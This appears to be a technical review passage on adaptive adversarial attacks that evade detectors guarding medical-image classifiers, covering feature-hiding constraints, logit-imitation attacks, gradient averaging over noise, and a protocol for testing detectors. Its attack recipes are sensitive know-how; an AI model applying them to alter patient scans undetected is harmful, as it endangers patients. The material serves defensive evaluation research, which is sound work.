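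The researchers give a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate only for attacks that ignored the detector. For those attacks, the AUC was 98.7% and the detection rate was 92.9% at 5% false positives. The equal-spread normal model used above for Metzen's detector predicts 93.4% from that AUC, so it fits well here. For detector-aware PGD, where the AUC was 82.4%, the same model predicts a detection rate of about 37% at 5% false positives and about 4% at 0.1%.

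A stronger attack could push these numbers lower. The paper says the attacks included "detector-aware optimization" but doesn't specify which loss they used, how many steps they took or whether they started from several random points. An attack that added the two losses with a poorly chosen weight would make the detector look better than it is. The paper also doesn't report how many of the detector-aware images still fooled the vision-language model, so the joint evasion rate is unknown.

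## Adaptive attacks on detectors for medical images

The attacks described so far mostly targeted detectors for photographs and handwritten digits. Detectors for medical scans fail at least as badly. One research group rebuilt published medical defences and attacked each one individually. Another group added a single term to ordinary attacks so that they weaken many detectors at once, even if the attacker doesn't know which one the hospital uses.

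### Two Gaussian detectors rebuilt and attacked

Levy and colleagues rebuilt five medical defences, checked that each performed about as well as its inventors had reported, and then designed an attack on each within the inventors' own perturbation budget. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging*, published in a workshop's proceedings in November 2024, Levy, Amit and colleagues called the work a "qualitative study". The figures below come from their January 2022 preprint.

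Only two of the five defences are detectors, and both fit Gaussians to the features in the classifier's last hidden layer. The other three modify the classifier, using an ensemble, a built-in denoiser or an extra type of layer. The new attacks cut the diagnostic accuracy of these three to 0%, 3% and 22.9%.

The first detector fits one Gaussian to the features of all clean scans. The obvious attack adds the Gaussian's log-likelihood to the attacker's objective, but this made the search numerically unstable. Levy and colleagues used the squared distance from the mean instead:

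$$\|f(x)-\mu\|_2^2 .$$

Plain distance from the mean ignores the covariance, so it is a crude substitute for the detector's real score. It works because both are lowest when a scan's features equal the mean. The distance there is zero whatever the covariance, and the detector scores the scan as the most normal possible.

The second detector fits a separate Gaussian to each diagnosis, and its classifier was also adversarially trained. The table shows the accuracy of each protected system.

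| Detector | Images | Clean | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | Chest X-ray, 14 conditions | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| One per diagnosis, adversarial training | Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| One per diagnosis, adversarial training | Retinal cross-sections | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

"Accuracy" here describes the classifier and detector together. For the second detector, it is 100% minus the "adversarial risk", which combines both networks' errors. An accuracy of 14.1% therefore means the attack succeeded on about 86% of the retinal scans.

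The preprint defines accuracy less precisely for the first detector, which was set to flag 5% of clean scans. The numbers are consistent with counting an attacked scan as correct if the detector flags it or the classifier still reads it correctly. The detector's AUC fell from 96.9% to 0%, so it would have flagged none of the attacked scans. The remaining 4% accuracy would then come from scans the classifier still read correctly.

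The second detector required a two-stage attack. The first stage lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct diagnosis to find the easiest wrong one. The second stage raised both the classifier's and the detector's confidence in that wrong diagnosis.

Levy and colleagues say this detector held up slightly better because its gradients were harder to compute. Adversarial training is probably the main reason, since they also say it stopped the simpler attack from working. The attacker also has to move the features into the cluster of one diagnosis, while the first detector accepts anything near the overall mean. The original attack had already cut this system's accuracy to about half. A better search might remove some of the remaining 14–19%.

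### Why ordinary attacks leave such a clear trace

In *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2020) give a short proof that partly explains why attacked medical scans are so easy to detect.

Take a classifier with two diagnoses, 0 and 1, and an attacker who wants diagnosis 1. Each logit is a weighted sum of the deep features, where feature $z_i$ has weight $w_{i0}$ for diagnosis 0 and $w_{i1}$ for diagnosis 1. If $p_1$ is the current probability of diagnosis 1, the attacker's loss falls fastest when each feature moves in proportion to

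$$(1-p_1)(w_{i1}-w_{i0}).$$

The weights are fixed and $1-p_1$ is always positive, so the loss pushes the features in the same direction at every step. For two features with weight differences of +0.5 and −0.2, the formula gives changes of +0.45 and −0.18 when $p_1$ is 0.1, and +0.05 and −0.02 when $p_1$ is 0.9. The second change is smaller but has the same direction.

BIM and PGD take steps of the same size however small the gradient becomes, because they use only the sign of each pixel's gradient. They push a scan that the classifier already misreads with 99.9% confidence as hard as one that has only just crossed the decision boundary. The scan's features can therefore end up far beyond those of any clean scan with the target diagnosis. This supports the suspicion that overly strong attacks explain much of the near-perfect detection that Ma and colleagues measured.

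With more than two diagnoses, the proof covers only the features whose weight is largest for the target diagnosis.

The proof applies equally to everyday photographs, so it can't explain why medical scans stand out more. Yao and colleagues investigated this with a stress test, using BIM to raise the average feature value as far as possible within a perturbation budget of 1/256. In a late layer of ResNet-50, the average for fundus photographs rose more than fivefold, from 0.375 to 2.048. For CIFAR-10 it rose 39%, from 0.190 to 0.264.

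Image size may explain some of this gap, because a CIFAR-10 photograph has far fewer pixels for the attacker to change. But when Yao, He and colleagues repeated the test with chest X-rays and the larger photographs of ImageNet in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), the medical features again moved more than those of the photographs.

### Hiding the features at every layer

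If a change of one grey level can move medical features this far, an attacker can also use it to steer them towards normal values. The hierarchical feature constraint does this in three steps:

1. Run clean training images with the target diagnosis through the classifier, and record the average of each channel at every layer.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted set of Gaussians, to these averages at each layer.
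3. At each step of an ordinary attack, find the most likely Gaussian for the altered scan at each layer, and add a penalty for the scan's distance from its mean.

The penalty is

$$J_{HFC} = \sum_{l} \frac{\lambda^l}{2}\,\big(f^l(x)-\mu^l\big)^{\top}(\Sigma^l)^{-1}\big(f^l(x)-\mu^l\big).$$

Here $f^l(x)$ holds the scan's channel averages at layer $l$, and $\mu^l$ and $\Sigma^l$ are the mean and covariance of the chosen Gaussian. The weight $\lambda^l$ is one divided by the number of channels, which keeps wide layers from dominating the sum. The attacker adds this penalty to the usual loss for changing the diagnosis.

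For example, suppose a single feature averages 2.0 in clean pneumonia X-rays, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the classifier reports pneumonia whenever the feature exceeds 1.5. An ordinary attack might raise the feature in a healthy patient's X-ray from 1.0 to 6.0, which is eight standard deviations above the pneumonia average. With $\lambda^l = 1$, the penalty would be 32. Raising the feature only to 2.3 would still cause the wrong diagnosis, but the penalty would be 0.18 and the feature would look typical of pneumonia.

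Kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), Mahalanobis distance and detectors trained on deep features all depend on attacked features differing from clean ones, so reducing that difference weakens all of them. The constraint covers every layer because a detector might use any of them. When Yao and colleagues tested detectors on one layer at a time, the constraint reduced detection performance at each layer, so moving the detector to another layer doesn't solve the problem.

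This attacker has the classifier's weights and some clean images but knows nothing about the detector. Levy's attacker knows more and could target the detector's score directly.

### What the detectors still catch on fundus photographs

Yao and colleagues tested six detectors on a ResNet-50 classifier for diabetic retinopathy, with an attack budget of 1/256. They used ordinary attacks to train the detectors that need attacked examples. The test set held about 220 fundus photographs that the classifier had classified correctly before the attack. The last column gives the detection rate at a false positive rate of 10%.

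| Detector | AUC, ordinary BIM | AUC, with constraint | Detection rate, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.0% | 74.2% | 20.5% |
| LID | 99.8% | 78.3% | 40.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Support vector machine | 99.5% | 28.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained neural network | 100% | 60.0% | 12.8% |
| Random switching-off of units | 58.9% | 37.4% | 0.0% |

The trained neural network is Metzen's detector subnetwork, with one copy at each layer and the copies' logits summed. The constrained attack changed the diagnosis of 99.5% of the photographs, and the detector missed 87% of those, so the joint evasion rate was about 87%. The detector's training data included no attacks with hidden features. Retraining it on such attacks might help, but these experiments didn't test that, and an attacker could then adapt again.

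LID did best, detecting 40.6% of adversarial images at a 10% false positive rate, but that false positive rate is far too high for a hospital. The equal-spread normal model used earlier predicts a similar detection rate, 43%, at that threshold, and about 2% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The Mahalanobis detector's AUC of 6.4% is far below chance because the attacked scans look more normal to it than clean ones. If 128 features follow a Gaussian, clean scans have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 128 from the mean, with a standard deviation of 16. An attack that reduces the squared distance to 60 puts the scan closer to the mean than almost any clean scan. As with Lapid's detectors, also flagging unusually low scores would help only until the attacker adapted.

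The attack doesn't need a detailed model of clean features. When Yao and colleagues varied the number of Gaussians per layer from 1 to 128, the trained network's AUC stayed between 60.7% and 64.9% and the Mahalanobis detector's between 5.6% and 8.6%. The average over all six detectors ranged from about 50% to 55%. (The 2023 paper prints an average of 57.8% for eight Gaussians, but the six values in that column average 52.1%.)

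The same paper contains another error. It reports an AUC of 8.9% and a detection rate of 46.7% at 10% false positives, but that detection rate requires an AUC of at least 42%. Neither error changes the overall pattern.

Yao and colleagues also compared the constraint with adaptive attacks aimed at one type of detector. An attack on the kernel density detector cut its AUC to 51.6%, lower than the constraint did, but left the trained network's AUC at 95.0%. A developer who tested the network only with this attack could truthfully report an AUC of 95% under an adaptive attack, even though the constraint lowers it to 60%.

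### Chest X-rays and three-dimensional brain scans

The constraint worked at least as well against most detectors for two other kinds of scan. One classifier distinguished chest X-rays showing pneumonia from normal ones. The other identified which of four causes was behind a brain haemorrhage from three-dimensional CT scans. The table gives AUCs under PGD with the constraint at 1/256. Without it, every detector in the table had an AUC of 100%.

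| Detector | Chest X-ray | Brain CT |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 82.3% | 61.5% |
| LID | 49.1% | 49.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Support vector machine | 5.8% | 75.5% |
| Trained neural network | 33.7% | not tested |

The attack changed 90.9% of the X-ray diagnoses and all of the CT diagnoses. The support vector machine did best on CT, detecting 51.5% of attacked scans at a 10% false positive rate. This number is rough because the test used only about 74 scans, all from one hospital's private collection.

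Three-dimensional classifiers also seem easier to fool. With budgets as small as 0.02/256, BIM changed more diagnoses on the CT scans than on the two-dimensional images. Shrinking the scans to an eighth as many values made the classifier noticeably more robust. This fits the linear model of a chest X-ray, where the effect of an attack grows with the number of pixels. The smallest budgets matter little in practice, though, because 0.02/256 is only about a third of one intensity level even in a 12-bit file.

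Rounding could also weaken the constraint at a budget of 1/256. The attack takes steps of 0.02 grey levels and adjusts many layers at once, but an 8-bit file can store only whole-level changes. The two papers don't describe rounding the images, so a real attacker might need a larger budget or a search that accounts for rounding.

A larger budget makes ordinary attacks easier to detect but makes attacks with the constraint harder to detect, because the attacker has more room to steer the features back.

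Adversarial versions of everyday photographs are harder to disguise than those of medical scans. Yao and colleagues report that attacks succeed less than 95% of the time at budgets under 0.5/256 on chest X-rays and under 8/256 on CIFAR-10. At twice those budgets, the constraint reduced the trained network's AUC to 31.8% on chest X-rays but only to 80.7% on CIFAR-10. The sensitive features that make ordinary attacks on medical scans easy to detect also make adversarial scans easier to disguise.

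Making feature-based detectors more sensitive could cause many false alarms. Yao and colleagues tested their last-layer penalty as a detector of unusual scans by pasting one medium-sized synthetic lesion into each chest X-ray. The penalty distinguished these X-rays from clean ones with an AUC of 94.8%, although the lesions caused only 0.5% of diagnoses to be wrong. A detector that is this sensitive to unfamiliar lesions would probably flag many patients with rare conditions.

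### Attackers without the weights

Yao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the classifier's architecture but not its weights. This attacker trains a substitute classifier on the same data and runs the constrained BIM attack on it, with a budget four times larger (4/256). The first two number columns give the share of diagnoses changed, without and then with the constraint. The last two give detector AUCs with the constraint.

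| Classifier and images | Changed, ordinary | Changed, with constraint | Mahalanobis | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fundus | 83.2% | 68.2% | 9.1% | 43.8% |
| VGG-16, fundus | 88.6% | 73.2% | 18.2% | 16.7% |
| ResNet-50, chest X-ray | 85.8% | 76.4% | 85.9% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16, chest X-ray | 98.3% | 88.9% | 8.6% | 69.5% |

Hiding the weights makes the attack harder. The constraint reduced the share of attacks that changed the diagnosis by 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the classifier, and two detectors still worked moderately well on chest X-rays with the ResNet-50 classifier. The larger budget also makes the changes easier to see, since it exceeds the limit Bortsova and colleagues set to keep changes subtle.

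The test was generous to the attacker in one respect, because both classifiers learned from the same images, which helps attacks transfer.

Levy and colleagues had more success with substitutes against the built-in denoiser. They trained several copies of the defended classifier, averaged the perturbations computed on them, and used the most effective adversarial images on the real system. The real system's accuracy on chest X-rays fell to 3%, compared with 43.2% under the original attack. The result shows that keeping a medical classifier's weights secret may not protect its diagnoses, but it doesn't extend to detectors, because the system had none.

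### The defenders' reply, and whether anyone has tested it

Yao, He and Zhou designed *Medical Aegis* to withstand adaptive attacks, including their own feature constraint attack. It appeared in November 2021, two months before Levy's preprint.

Its first part, called Cushion, removes an image's high-frequency components, the fine variation between neighbouring pixels. This removes much of a typical perturbation but keeps the overall shape of the anatomy, so it weakens the attack with little effect on diagnoses of clean images.

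The second part, Shield, is a set of small networks, one for each diagnosis, that predict the classifier's logits from its early layers. The system flags a scan if the classifier's actual logits differ too much from the prediction.

Suppose an attacker alters an X-ray showing pneumonia so that the classifier gives "normal" a logit of 5. The attack barely changes the early layers' activations, so Shield might predict a logit of only 2, and the gap of 3 would trigger the alarm. On a clean X-ray of a healthy patient, Shield might predict 4.6.

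Shield improves on the earlier detectors by checking whether early and late layers agree. Making each layer look typical of the target diagnosis isn't enough if the early layers still indicate another one. In the stress test on fundus photographs, the attack raised the average feature value by 446% in a late layer but by only 77% twelve layers earlier, which suggests that early layers are harder to manipulate.

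In *Medical Aegis*, Yao and colleagues report near-perfect AUCs for their detector against most attacks they tested, including the feature constraint. The detector did less well on fundus photographs under the Carlini–Wagner attack, with AUCs of 92–94%. Under the equal-spread normal model, a detector with an AUC of 93% would catch about 16% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

They also attacked the classifier and Shield together, which is the most important test. However, in the paper's formula for that attack, the Shield term has the opposite sign from the one in Shield's training loss. This may be a misprint. If the code used the formula as printed, the attack would have increased the mismatch that Shield looks for and made the scans easier to detect.

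No independent attack on *Medical Aegis* seems to have been published as of October 2026. There are good reasons to expect one to succeed, since Bryniarski and colleagues evaded a detector trained on inner activations and Wang and colleagues got past a filter that removes fine detail.

By Tramèr's theorem, if a detector could catch every possible attack near-perfectly, a near-perfect classifier would exist for attacks with half the perturbation budget. A convincing test would compute gradients through Cushion and alternate between steps that change the diagnosis and steps that reduce Shield's mismatch, as in Bryniarski's selective attack.

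### Medical detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent medical detectors have been tested even less against adaptive attacks, and no such attack on any medical detector seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Even ordinary attacks have had limited study in some areas. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes research on attacking chest X-ray models as "comparatively limited".

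Researchers test adaptive attacks more often on photographs than on medical images. *USAD*, for example, includes an attack with full access to both the classifier and the detector. However, this attack subtracts the detector's score from the classifier's loss, and fixing the balance between the two can make an attack weaker than it needs to be.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* claims that adaptive attacks on its medical detector are impossible, but doesn't test one. The detector adds slight random noise to an image, usually with a standard deviation of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and checks how far the classifier's prediction moves. The paper argues that an adaptive attack would have difficulty surviving this noise. It reports an average detection rate of 94.8% at 3.0% false positives on chest X-rays, brain MRI and fundus photographs.

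The paper's test attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, and the researchers discarded the attacks that failed. Noise can most easily push an image back across the decision boundary when the image has barely crossed it.

An attacker who continues past the boundary may avoid this. In the linear chest X-ray model, noise of this strength typically moves the pneumothorax score by about 0.07, which could easily reverse a diagnosis at a score of +0.01. The attack in that example ended at +0.97, where the noise would change the probability by only about one percentage point, no more than it would for the original scan.

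Real classifiers aren't linear, so the attacker might also need to search for an image that gets the same wrong diagnosis under many samples of noise. Carlini and Wagner used nearly the same method to evade the detector that randomly switches off units.

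## Testing a detector before relying on it

A detector may pass an adaptive test only because the test attack was weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, some of them detectors. Nearly all the inventors had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen using techniques that were already well known.

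They also argue that no tool can automate this work, because each attack has to fit the defence it targets. AutoAttack, the leading automated package at the time, only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely, and it doesn't directly apply to detectors. The steps below give an order for the work, but someone still has to study the detector and design an attack for it.

### State what the attacker knows and may change

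The developer first writes down what the attacker is assumed to have, such as the architecture, the weights, the training data, the threshold, and the ability to submit scans and see the output. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that a convincing test gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training method and the ability to submit images. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time, since a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. For a detector inside a commercial product, the test should give the attacker all the weights, because a buyer can extract them.

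The developer also states the perturbation budget, which parts of the scan the attacker may change, and how often the attacker may submit the same scan. Repeated submissions matter if the system makes random choices. Tramèr and colleagues found that one randomised defence misread unaltered images 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the system made a mistake. If such a detector flags an altered scan 80% of the time, the probability that at least one of five submissions passes is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%.

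The result should be a claim that others can try to disprove, such as "At a 0.1% false positive rate, at most 5% of attacks that change pixels by up to 2/255 both change the diagnosis and go unflagged, even if the attacker has both networks' weights."

### Fix the threshold on clean scans from each site

Next, the developer chooses a false positive rate, sets the threshold on clean scans from each hospital and scanner, and measures the rate again on new clean scans from the same places. Pooling the results can hide a site where the detector flags far too many clean scans. Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report the detection rate at 1% false positives, preferably with the full curve of detection rate against false positive rate. A hospital will need a false positive rate below 1%, because nearly all its scans are clean.

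The threshold and both networks then stay fixed. If the developer changes the detector after an attack succeeds, someone has to design a new attack for the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare running the final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data. Tuning the detector against that attack makes the result unreliable, just as tuning a model on its test data would.

### Run strong attacks that ignore the detector

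The developer should first test the detector against attacks by someone unaware of it, because a detector that misses these has already failed. Adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade the detector, come afterward. Carlini and Wagner accept FGSM, a single-step attack, as an initial check but not as the only one. The developer should also use iterative attacks and vary how confidently the imaging model assigns the wrong label to the altered image.

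Feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image, shows why an attack's confidence setting matters. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, bypassed it without using any knowledge of the detector. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack and raised its confidence setting, the margin by which the wrong class must lead, starting from the original paper's value of 10. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for attacks that could succeed with any wrong class, using a detection threshold that allowed under 5% false positives.

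| Margin | Attacks that succeeded | Average length of perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.27 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.42 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.83 |

The perturbations also grew, to about five times their original length at a margin of 50, so a tester who sets a limit on perturbation size can raise the margin only until the perturbations reach that limit. Medical classifiers probably allow a large margin within the limit, since tiny changes to a scan already move their features a long way. Athalye and colleagues found that local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector that researchers have tried on medical scans, also misses high-confidence adversarial images when the attacker ignores the detector. Its inventors had tried an adaptive attack, but it failed to evade the detector.

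The developer should then run attacks that the detector never trained on, including ones that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, change only a few pixels, or alter only the lesion. The developer should also include attacks that are weak against the classifier. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reported that its detector caught at least 98% of targeted Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10 but only 21% of FGSM images.

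### Attack the classifier and the detector together

The adaptive attack needs an objective that improves only when the attack gets closer to succeeding. One of the thirteen defences had a separate detector for each class and used only the one for the class that the classifier predicted. Its inventors tested it with an attack that raised the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, which wasted much of the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, tried each in turn and kept the best result. This lowered the system's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% at a 5% false positive rate. They had initially expected this defence to hold, and wrote that its inventors seemed to have done everything right.

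The developer should try several attack objectives. The combined model of Carlini and Wagner and the selective and orthogonal attacks of Bryniarski and colleagues are good starting points. The attack can also match the logits or deep features of a real, clean scan that has the diagnosis the attacker wants the model to give. This can work even if the objective doesn't include the detector.

Some detectors include a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues get around this by running the real step to compute the output and substituting a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. For rounding, the substitute can simply leave the image unchanged. If the detector adds random noise $\eta$, the attacker averages the gradient over $n$ draws of it:

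$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\ell(x+\eta)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\eta_i).$$

The attack also needs enough steps and several random starting points. Tramèr and colleagues criticise one defence's original evaluation for using only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, when restarts alone can often cut accuracy by 10% or more. Their own attack averaged gradients over thousands of slightly different copies of each image and reduced that defence's accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%.

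No fixed number of attack steps is always enough, so the developer should keep adding steps and restarts until the result stops changing. For the defence with one detector per class, doubling the steps to 200 and using 10 restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. This is reasonable evidence that searching longer with the same objective would lower accuracy little further, though a better objective might still do so.

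### Attack from a substitute

The developer then runs transfer attacks, using a substitute detector trained on different scans, to estimate what an attacker without the weights could do. The results also provide a check on the white-box attack, which should do at least as well.

Withstanding transfer attacks is weak evidence that a detector is robust. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally if they start from different random weights.

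If the product runs several detectors, the test attack should target all of them at once. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined the detectors of Metzen and Gong with a kernel density detector on CIFAR-10 and flagged an image if any of the three did. Evading all three took a perturbation only 60% larger than fooling the unprotected classifier, and the perturbation was still too faint to see. Of the images made to evade Metzen's detector, 92% also evaded the kernel density detector.

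### Count the scans that get past both networks

Developers should report the joint evasion rate at the fixed false positive rate. This is the share of attacked scans that both fool the classifier and get past the detector. For example, a developer could take 1,000 scans that the classifier reads correctly and attack each one twice, once with an attack that ignores the detector and once with an adaptive attack that also tries to evade it.

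| | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scans attacked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misclassified | 980 | 900 |
| Misclassified and flagged | 930 | 60 |
| Misclassified and not flagged | 50 | 840 |
| Joint evasion rate | 5% | 84% |

Against an attacker who knows the detector, the detector catches only 7% of successful attacks (60 of 900), and the attacker has a more than four-in-five chance of changing a diagnosis unnoticed. If the developer publishes only the non-adaptive column, where the detector catches 95% of successful attacks (930 of 980), a hospital might conclude that this chance is only one in twenty.

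Reporting only how often each attack fools the classifier would also mislead readers, because the adaptive attack would look weaker even though it is more dangerous. It fools the classifier 90% of the time, compared with 98% for the other attack, because it uses some of its perturbation to evade the detector.

An attacker can try both attacks and use whichever works. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best on it, instead of reporting the attack with the best average. If 20 of the 50 scans that got through in the non-adaptive test were not among the 840, the joint evasion rate would be 86%. The developer should also release the code so that others can look for better attacks. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they studied because the inventors hadn't released their code.

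### Signs that the test attack is failing

A gradient-based attack fails if the gradients don't show which changes to the image would fool the model. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated. Rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, random noise makes it change from one step to the next, and a calculation with very many layers can make it tiny or enormous. Seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference relied on this effect. Athalye and colleagues defeated six completely and one partly, because an attacker can usually approximate the gradient in another way.

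Several results should make a tester suspicious:

- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker, as happened with Lapid and colleagues' retrained detectors. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, and a much larger one should help a lot.
- Transfer attacks do better than white-box ones. An attacker with the real weights could run the transfer attack too, so the white-box attack should never come second. One defence that recoded pixel values had 80% accuracy under its inventors' white-box attack but 67% under a transfer attack. Athalye and colleagues then reduced it to 30%.
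- An unlimited budget still fails. With no limit, an attacker could replace the whole scan with another patient's clean scan that the classifier gives the desired diagnosis. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 99.9% of such scans would pass, so the joint evasion rate should be close to 100%.
- A single step does better than many, or random guessing finds adversarial images where the gradient search finds none. In either case, the search is probably stuck.
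- Two similar attacks give very different results. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one common loss and 32% with another, when the gap is usually a few percentage points. The inventors' code had left out the step that takes the sign of each gradient.

These signs show that a test is unreliable, but a test can also be unreliable without showing any of them.

### A noise detector that fell from 71% to zero

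Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the published tests of a detector that Roth and co-workers introduced in 2019. The detector adds random noise to an image and checks how the classifier's logits change. Let $y$ be the predicted class and $i$ any other class, so that the lead of $y$ over $i$ is $L(x) = z_y(x) - z_i(x)$. The detector measures how much of that lead disappears, on average, under noise:

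$$L(x) - \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[L(x+\eta)\big].$$

The detector flags the image if this drop exceeds a threshold for any class $i$. The idea is that noise barely affects the prediction for a clean image but disrupts the prediction for an adversarial one. Roth and co-workers reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. They also tried an adaptive attack, PGD with gradients averaged over the noise, which rarely succeeded.

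To see why, Tramèr and colleagues looked at the lead with and without noise separately. The hypothetical numbers below show the pattern they found, with a threshold of 2.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 5 | 1 | No |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest change | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 | Yes |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 | Yes |
| PGD averaged over noise | 45 | 38 | 7 | Yes |
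| Imitation of a clean image | 6 | 5 | 1 | No |

The Carlini–Wagner attack stops so close to the decision boundary that noise pushes the image back across it. PGD goes much too far past the boundary and gives the wrong class an abnormally large lead, which can drop sharply when noise is added. Averaging over the noise during the attack makes the wrong label more stable but doesn't stop its lead from growing.

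The successful attack aimed for an ordinary lead. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to bring the altered image's logits as close as possible to the clean image's:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector flagged only 17% of the images. A more elaborate version, which used ten kinds of noise and ran the classifier thousands of times per image, flagged 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged this objective over the noise, the attack still fooled the classifier every time, and the detector flagged none of the images.

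Roth and colleagues therefore handled the randomness correctly but chose the wrong objective. A developer using a similar detector could pair it with an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits are harder to imitate. Tramèr and colleagues did not establish how well that combination would work.

### Earlier detectors that transform the image

Roth's detector belongs to a family of detectors that transform an image and measure how the prediction changes. Feature squeezing is the best-known example. Xu and co-workers make simplified copies of the image, one with fewer colour levels and two smoothed in different ways, and run the classifier on the original and each copy. For each copy, they add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original's. The score is the largest of these sums and ranges from 0 to 2.

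The detector caught 98.2% of successful adversarial images made from handwritten digits and 84.5% of those made from CIFAR-10 images when the attacker did not take the detector into account. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports accuracies of 98.8% and 87.5%, respectively, against Carlini–Wagner attacks.

He and colleagues then searched for images that got the same wrong label with and without smoothing, and kept those that the full detector accepted. They succeeded for every image they tried on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations were about three times as large as for an unprotected classifier, but still very faint. The altered images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for untouched images, and a lower score means the detector rates an image as less suspicious.

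Carlini and Wagner also tested a 3 × 3 blur, which removed 80% of low-confidence attacks. An attacker who didn't account for the blur needed a perturbation three times as large to fool the classifier. But a blur works like an extra layer at the start of the classifier, and when Carlini and Wagner included it in the attack, the perturbation didn't have to be any larger than it was without the blur.

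Randomness hasn't protected such defences either. One defence randomly resized each image and added a random border before classifying it. Its inventors called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging gradients over the choices, and it reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Another detector combined a noise test with a check for overconfidence, which counted the attack steps needed to change the image's label. Tramèr and colleagues made an image that the classifier confidently misread, then searched along the line between that image and the original for a point that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to zero, and the detector flagged none of the attacks.

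### Applying the test to a radiology detector

The detector in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* is a close relative of Roth's. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska add random noise to a scan eight times and take the median change in the classifier's output, which is a probability of disease between 0 and 1. They flag the scan if the change exceeds

$$\theta = 2\cdot \mathrm{std}(t),$$

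where $t$ is the set of changes that noise causes in clean scans. The method needs no training and is easy to add to an existing product.

They tested it on chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia, brain MRI scans with and without tumours, and retinal photographs with and without disease. The chest test set held 624 images and the retinal test set held 640. The table gives detection rates, each followed by the false positive rate, averaged over the FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool attacks.

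| Classifier | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% / 2.5% | 97.9% / 2.2% | 93.0% / 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% / 3.7% | 98.1% / 1.8% | 93.7% / 4.4% |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2% / 4.0% | 94.1% / 2.2% | 89.0% / 2.3% |

Some results were weaker than these averages, such as 81.7% for FGSM on retinal photographs with ResNet50V2. FGSM changed 71% of diagnoses, and the detector missed an average of 6.9% of those images, which gives a joint evasion rate of about 5%. For PGD, the rate was slightly over 4%. The published results correspond to the non-adaptive column of the worked example, and there are no results for the adaptive column.

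Even the non-adaptive figures may be too favourable. The best noise level was 0.01 for DeepFool and usually higher for the other attacks, but a hospital wouldn't know which attack to prepare for. The paper doesn't mention using separate scans to choose the noise level and threshold. It also reports that detection on chest X-rays rose to 98.0% when the researchers kept only scans whose original prediction was within 0.2 of the correct answer. A hospital couldn't select scans this way because it wouldn't have the correct answer or, after an attack, the original prediction.

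The paper's conclusion lists "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths, but the main text says only that such an attack would be difficult. Since at least 2017, researchers have known how to make attacks that survive noise.

This detector may be easier to evade than Roth's because it compares probabilities instead of logits. Suppose noise lowers an attacked scan's logit for disease by 3. If the attack stopped just past the decision boundary, at a logit of 0.1, the probability falls from 52% to 5%, which is easy to detect. If the attack continued to a logit of 8, the probability falls only from 99.97% to 99.3%. PGD's overconfidence, which helped Roth's detector catch it, would therefore make it harder for this detector to catch.

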